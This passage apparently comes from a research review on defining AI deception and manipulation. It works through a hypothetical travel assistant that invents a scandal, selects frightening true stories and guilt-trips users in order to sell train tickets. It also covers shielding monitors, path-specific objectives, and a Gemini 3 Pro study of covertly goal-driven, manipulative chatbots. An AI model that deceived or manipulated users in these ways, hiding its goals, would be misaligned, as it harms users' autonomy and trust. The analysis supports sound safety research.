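Ward, MacDermott and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. This addition guaranteed the outcome and changed GPT-4's behaviour, so by the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, in which case the test gave the wrong answer. Or it may have known all along, and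 the explicit mention led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, in which case the test may have been right. A researcher can only guarantee an outcome for a chatbot by telling it something, and that information may also affect its behaviour in other ways.

Smith and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with language models. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because we roughly know what it wants, such as food or safety. We are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and its apparent beliefs can shift with the wording of a prompt. The most convincing evidence of deceit is an action that contradicts what someone has said, but a chatbot that only talks takes no such actions. Smith and colleagues suggest that systems that act, such as coding agents, may be easier to judge.

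### Applying the definition to the travel messages

None of these papers discusses the travel assistant, but we can apply the three conditions to it. Suppose the assistant messages only users who haven't yet chosen the train. It then intends the booking, because it wouldn't message a user whose booking was already certain.

Message (a), the invented scandal, is deception if the user avoids the airline because of it and would have flown had she known the airline was safe. The assistant doesn't believe the scandal, since it would tell the story whether or not it was true.

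For message (b), the definition avoids the question of whether a series of true crash stories implies something false, which divided Cohen and his critics. Suppose the user takes the train as though flying were dangerous, but would have flown if she had known the real risk. The assistant has deceived her if it would have sent the stories no matter how safe flying was. Another user might be so frightened by the stories that she would refuse to board even if she knew that flying was safe. She fails the second half of the belief test, so the assistant has not deceived her.

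Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, likewise read the definition as covering true statements and strategic omissions. They report that a deceptive game character relied on misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8 percent of the time. Checking its statements for falsehoods would therefore have missed nearly all of its deception.

Message (c) meets the first condition, as the others do. The assistant makes the user feel guilty to get her to buy a train ticket, and it wouldn't do so if she were taking the train anyway. But if she is fully informed, she isn't acting on a false belief, so the message fails the second condition and is not deception. This matches the usual view that (c) is manipulation without deception.

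The result changes if the user is uncertain. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that her seat on the plane will add noticeably to emissions, and that in fact it won't. She would fly if she didn't feel guilty, but the guilt makes the risk unbearable, so she books the train. She now acts as though the claim were true, and would have flown had she known it was false. If the assistant would have sent the same message whether or not the claim was true, it doesn't believe the claim, and all three conditions hold. The definition counts this as deception even though the assistant stated every fact correctly and her estimate stayed at 30 percent.

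This happens because the definition equates believing something with acting as if it were true. Ward and colleagues note that treating belief as all-or-nothing may be less precise than measuring it by degrees. Measuring by degrees would help here if we compared the target's estimate with what it would have been under an honest policy. In the war game, an honest weak signaller would have retreated, and the target would have put the chance of strength at zero instead of 90 percent, so the bluff would still count as deception. The guilty traveller's estimate would have been 30 percent either way, so the guilt would not count.

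In Starace and colleagues' classification of influence, an agent persuades someone if it gets them to accept a claim while operating as though the claim is true, and deceives them if it does not operate that way. The classification has no separate category for manipulation. An assistant that made a user feel guilty while operating as though all its claims were true would count as persuading her, just like one that calmly gave her the figures in (d).

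### Training agents not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues compare two ways of preventing deception. One uses path-specific objectives. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed these for parts of the world that an agent should not use as a means to its ends, such as a user's preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a person is blocking an agent's short route to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects a reward of 10. Under a path-specific objective, training scores each plan as though the person had not moved. Pushing then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long route for a reward of 1.

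In the war game, Sahbane and colleagues remove the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision during training. The signaller can no longer gain by influencing the target, so it learns the honest policy of doing whatever suits its type. But removing the arrow also removes any incentive to teach, persuade or coordinate.

Their second game shows the drawback of removing the arrow. The signaller sees 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and reports a number to the target, which bets on what the signaller saw. The signaller normally gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would gain more if the target bet on the next number up (with 0 following 2). Without any safeguard, it learns to lie in those cases and report honestly the rest of the time, and the target still does best by trusting it. With the arrow removed, nothing the signaller says affects its payoff, so it learns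 nothing, and the target has to guess.

The alternative is shielding, in which a monitor checks each new policy before the agent can adopt it. Training starts from a policy the researchers know to be safe. When the algorithm finds a better-performing policy, the monitor tests it against the three conditions for deception in every possible setting of the game, and rejects any policy that is deceptive in even one setting. In both games, the shielded signaller learned the best honest policy. In the second game, this meant always reporting the true number, so the target could rely completely on its reports.

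Sahbane and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. The games last one step, and the best policies are easy to work out by hand. The target has a fixed policy, so it never learns to distrust the signaller or recognise a new trick. Checking every setting may be impossible in a realistic problem, so a monitor might have to test a sample. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and the researchers don't know how reliably it leads to a good one. Someone also has to give the algorithm the proposition at issue, such as "the signaller is strong". That is simple in a war game, but a chatbot monitor would need a list of all the false beliefs that users might form.

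Even a perfect deception check would allow some manipulation. If the travel assistant were trained with shielding, the monitor would reject the invented scandal but let the assistant guilt-trip fully informed users. Shielding adopts the best-performing policy that passes the check, so if guilt sold more tickets than accurate figures did, the assistant would learn to use guilt. A path-specific objective that removed its incentive to influence the user's choice would prevent this, but it would also remove the incentive to give useful advice.

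Removing an incentive also does not remove the influence itself. When Farquhar and colleagues applied their method to a simulated recommender system, users' tastes still drifted, though more slowly. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they were shown, even when the recommendations were random.

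## Manipulation that causes no false belief, and whether it is a separate harm

Even a perfect check for deception would not stop the travel assistant from making fully informed users feel guilty. To rule out message (c), developers need a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on false beliefs. The main proposals disagree about whether to base that definition on how the influence works, what the person notices, or the outcome for the person.

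### Defining manipulation by its method

Kenton and colleagues, who took their definition of deception from animal signalling, wrote a companion definition of manipulation. A system's message is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and does so for at least one of these reasons:

- the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state; or
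- the person is under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it says.

This definition uses "or" to combine the accounts that Noggle distinguishes. Like their definition of deception, it excludes mere error through the benefit condition and does not require the system to have an intention.

Kenton and colleagues list guilt-tripping among their examples, but it isn't obvious which reason covers message (c). If the guilt is in proportion to the real emissions, the user's mental state isn't faulty, and if she thinks it over, nothing has bypassed her deliberation. The remaining reason is pressure. An assistant that threatened to stop talking to her would clearly be imposing a penalty. Guilt is a penalty too, but it comes partly from her own conscience.

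The definition is also very broad. Kenton and colleagues concede that it covers graphic images of the dangers of smoking, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that briefly create a false belief for the punchline. They would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it helps people, and suggest that some entertainment might not count if the system makes clear that it is entertainment. The benefit condition won't exclude the jokes, because a system trained on user ratings benefits when someone laughs.

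Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes instead of fixing a single definition:

- **Incentives:** does training reward the system for changing people?
- **Intent:** can we understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective?
- **Covertness:** how unaware is the person of the way the system is trying to change them?
- **Harm:** does the influence leave the person worse off?

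In one example, a recommender system steers users into a long video series. They keep watching because of the time they have already spent, which is the sunk cost fallacy. This can happen without them believing anything false about the videos.

Each axis creates problems for a definition of manipulation. If the definition doesn't require intent, a system that tries random actions during training could count as manipulative by accident. Judging harm requires comparing how the person fared with how they would have fared otherwise, and for a recommender system that baseline could be a random feed, a chronological one or a competitor's. But if the definition drops harm and counts all intentional influence as manipulation, software that picks maths exercises would count as manipulating its students whenever it teaches them something.

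### Defining it by where the person ends up

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, ignores the method of influence and compares people with better-informed versions of themselves. A person is in semi-ideal conditions if someone has shown her all the available information relevant to a question or choice, and she has had enough time to think about it. "Available" means available to humanity, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions, because he wants researchers to be able to put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they say.

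A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her choice further from the one she would endorse under those conditions.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.6 probability that flying is safer than taking the train, but would endorse 0.7 under semi-ideal conditions. Crash stories that lower her estimate to 0.3 deceive her, because they move her from 0.1 to 0.4 away from the estimate she would endorse. An airline's assistant that raised her estimate to 0.95 would also deceive her, because she would then be 0.25 away. Raising it to 0.75 would not, because that brings her closer. For more general cases, Tarsney suggests Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Its value, measured from the estimate she would endorse,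 is almost the same for the two deceptive changes (0.34 and 0.32, against 0.02 at the start), because it penalises overconfidence heavily.

If flying really is safer, the push to 0.95 is a strange case of deception, because it only makes her more confident of something true. The traditional definition would not count it as deception. Tarsney chose his standard because he doesn't want developers or regulators to decide which beliefs are correct. If the aim were justified belief, he argues, an AI system might conceal evidence about vaccine side effects so that people kept believing, rightly, that vaccines are generally safe.

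Message (c) can be manipulative without being deceptive. It leaves the user's beliefs unchanged, but she takes the train when, fully informed and with time to think, she would have endorsed flying. A message can also deceive without manipulating, as when the assistant tells its invented safety scandal to someone who is taking the train anyway because it is cheaper, and who would endorse that choice. The story moves her belief about the airline away from what she would endorse, but doesn't change her choice. So on Tarsney's account neither concept contains the other, whereas Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

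His test can also classify the same message in different ways. If the user who felt guilty would have endorsed taking the train after thinking it through, (c) did not manipulate her, however bad it made her feel. If people tend to misread the accurate figures in (d) at a glance but would understand them with more time, (d) could count as deceptive.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that if people know a system is influencing them, it is persuading them if they agree to the influence and coercing them if they don't. Bělohrad said much the same about influence that people see through but cannot resist. Cohen's drug representatives are a counterexample to both arguments. Carroll and colleagues' account of coercion raises another problem, because they follow the philosopher Allen Wood in saying that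 coercion leaves its target with only one acceptable option. By that definition, a traveller who notices that the assistant is guilt-tripping her isn't being coerced, because she can still board the plane.

Tarsney says manipulation need not be covert, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what is going on. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, add guilt trips as another example and treat covertness only as a useful proxy.

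The disagreement is partly about what must be hidden. Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which covers cases where a person is unaware of the attempt to influence her, how it works, or its effect on her decision. In (c), the user can see the attempt, but she may not realise how much her decision came from guilt rather than her own priorities, and she doesn't know that the assistant profits from train tickets. If any such gap in awareness makes influence covert, almost all influence by AI systems is covert, since few people understand how a recommender system works. But if the attempt itself must be hidden, (c) isn't manipulation.

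Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether they noticed a system influencing them may prompt them to say yes, and even the system's designers may not understand its strategy. Covertness makes more sense as a risk factor than as part of the definition. Telling users about the assistant's stake would help them resist the guilt, whether or not manipulation has to be covert.

### Whether the method is a harm in itself

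*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that a way of influencing people does to their autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what they then believe or do. On this account, manipulation always does process harm and rational persuasion never does, but both can lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder.

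If El-Sayed and colleagues are right, manipulation can wrong a person even if all her beliefs are true. They distinguish influence that bypasses reason from influence that counters it. The second kind stirs up feelings that the person is aware of but that conflict with her considered judgment. Message (c) can do this if the user still thinks flying is the better choice but books the train because she can't bear the guilt. El-Sayed and colleagues follow Noggle in treating this as a wrong in itself, although other considerations may outweigh it.

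Tarsney objects that a process test classifies beneficial influence as objectionable. A system might bypass deliberation because it is so trustworthy that people simply take its advice, or appeal to intuitions and rules of thumb that lead them to wise choices. He judges influence by whether people end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection.

The trustworthy adviser is a weak counterexample, because relying on an adviser with a good record is reasonable. The smoking images are harder to dismiss. A defender of process harm could say that using them wrongs people slightly but saves enough lives to justify it. That reply sounds absurd for jokes, because the listeners have agreed to be fooled for a moment. A process test therefore needs an exception for influence that people have accepted. Carroll and colleagues allow for this when they say that someone could meaningfully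 ask a recommender system to get them to learn more maths.

Judging only by results also ignores why the assistant chose its method. Suppose again that the guilty traveller would have endorsed the train on reflection. The assistant used guilt because it sells tickets, and would have used it just as readily on someone who would regret the trip. She can fairly complain about that even if she is pleased with the train. Tarsney would assess a whole system across many people and choices, so the assistant might still score badly overall, but under his test it did nothing wrong in her case.

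Both sides accept that manipulation can be bad without deception. Tarsney also counts (c) as manipulation when it leads the user to a choice she would reject. The two sides disagree about cases where the method is objectionable but the choice is fine.

El-Sayed and colleagues also have practical reasons for focusing on process. They think that people agree more about which methods are harmful than about which outcomes are, and that developers can do more about methods. They also predict that manipulative methods will lead to more harmful outcomes, because such methods make it harder for people to choose well.

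### What European law prohibits

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation depends on both the technique and its result. *Article 5* covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

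The EU AI Act's ban lists manipulative and deceptive techniques as alternatives, so it can apply when nobody believes anything false. The original proposal named only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to manipulative and deceptive techniques being added, and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour unintentionally.

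A separate paragraph covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Sorena's *EU AI Act Article 5*, a compliance guide, lists these as vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. A bias that nearly everyone has, like the availability heuristic behind message (b), doesn't obviously fit any of these. The Parliament's draft of June 2023, which Franklin and colleagues quote, also listed personality traits. That wording might have covered an assistant that picked out guilt-prone users.

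Article 5's harm threshold excludes most of the travel examples anyway. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, but only if it is significant. Taking a train instead of a plane rarely causes significant harm, so Article 5 would probably permit even the invented scandal in (a), though other laws might not.

### DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

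*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used the framework from El-Sayed and colleagues to measure process and outcome separately. The researchers ran nine studies on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated it again. The researchers then invited them to act on their view, for example by signing a petition, investing bonus money in the fictitious fund they preferred, or giving up part of a bonus for a trial of a fictitious food supplement.

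A third of the participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The rest read information cards, which were also one-sided, so the study compares a persuasive chatbot with persuasive text.

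The table gives odds ratios comparing the chatbot with the cards. A value of 1 means the chatbot did no better than the cards, and an asterisk marks results whose 95 percent confidence interval includes 1.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Told not to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Policy: strengthened view | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Policy: donated money | 1.25* | 1.25* |
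| Finance: changed sides | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Finance: strengthened view | 4.76 | 3.53 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Health: changed sides | 1.42 | 0.79* |
| Health: strengthened view | 1.04* | 0.73 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 1.16* | 1.02* |

In finance, 62 percent of participants changed sides when the version told not to deceive tried to win them over, compared with 35 percent of those who read cards. Both versions also made people more willing to sign a petition, with odds ratios of 1.34 and 1.25.

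The odds ratios exaggerate how much the effect of the version told to manipulate varied by topic. That version strengthened the views of 49 percent of participants in finance, 56 percent in policy and 59 percent in health. The cards did so for 17, 47 and 58 percent, respectively. The large difference in finance is therefore due in large part to the cards' weak effect there, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards may explain part of the pattern.

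To measure process, they had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, social pressure and false promises. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of responses from the version told to manipulate and 8.8 percent of those from the other version. In simulated conversations, with a language model as the participant, the rate was 1.9 percent when the chatbot only had to help someone decide, and a covert goal alone raised it to 22.3 percent. This increase supports Kenton and colleagues' emphasis on what a system gains from its influence.

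Using more cues did not reliably improve results. In the policy conversations, the version told to manipulate used cues over three times as often, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any outcome. Across all three topics, nine of twelve comparisons between them showed no significant difference. Health was the main exception, where 55 percent of people changed sides with the version told to manipulate and 41 percent did with the other. But the researchers didn't count cues in the health conversations.

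The results for individual cues are mixed. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the chatbot appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. No cue was significantly associated with what participants went on to do. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt mostly with people who were already resisting persuasion. The cue counts are also unreliable in difficult cases. The judging model was 94.8 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57.3 percent on a set chosen to be hard.

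The version told not to deceive is an imperfect test of non-deceptive manipulation. The chatbot could deceive despite the instruction, and some of the cues are deceptive. The researchers' definition of an appeal to fear, for instance, includes exaggerating real dangers and fabricating new ones. This version also hid its goal. Participants gave it average scores of 3.70 out of 5 on policy and 3.56 on finance for offering a balanced and objective perspective, so many probably held a false belief about the chatbot itself.

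The measure of success also counts every change of mind, including those caused by good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". More than nine in ten policy responses from the version told not to deceive contained none of the eight cues, so ordinary one-sided argument may have caused most of the changes of mind. To isolate the effect of guilt, researchers would need to give two groups the same facts and disclosure of the chatbot's goal, and add an appeal to guilt for only one group.

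The study also doesn't show whether anyone ended up worse off. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, describes manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, but the experiments recorded only whether people moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing. Tarsney would compare people's views before the conversation, their views after it, and the views they endorse after seeing all the information and having time to think. The researchers collected only the first two. Tarsney considers the full comparison unrealistic at scale because it would take thousands of hours of human work for each model. It may be feasible for a single important model, since the study's 10,101 participants would have spent more than 2,500 hours in total even if each took only 15 minutes.
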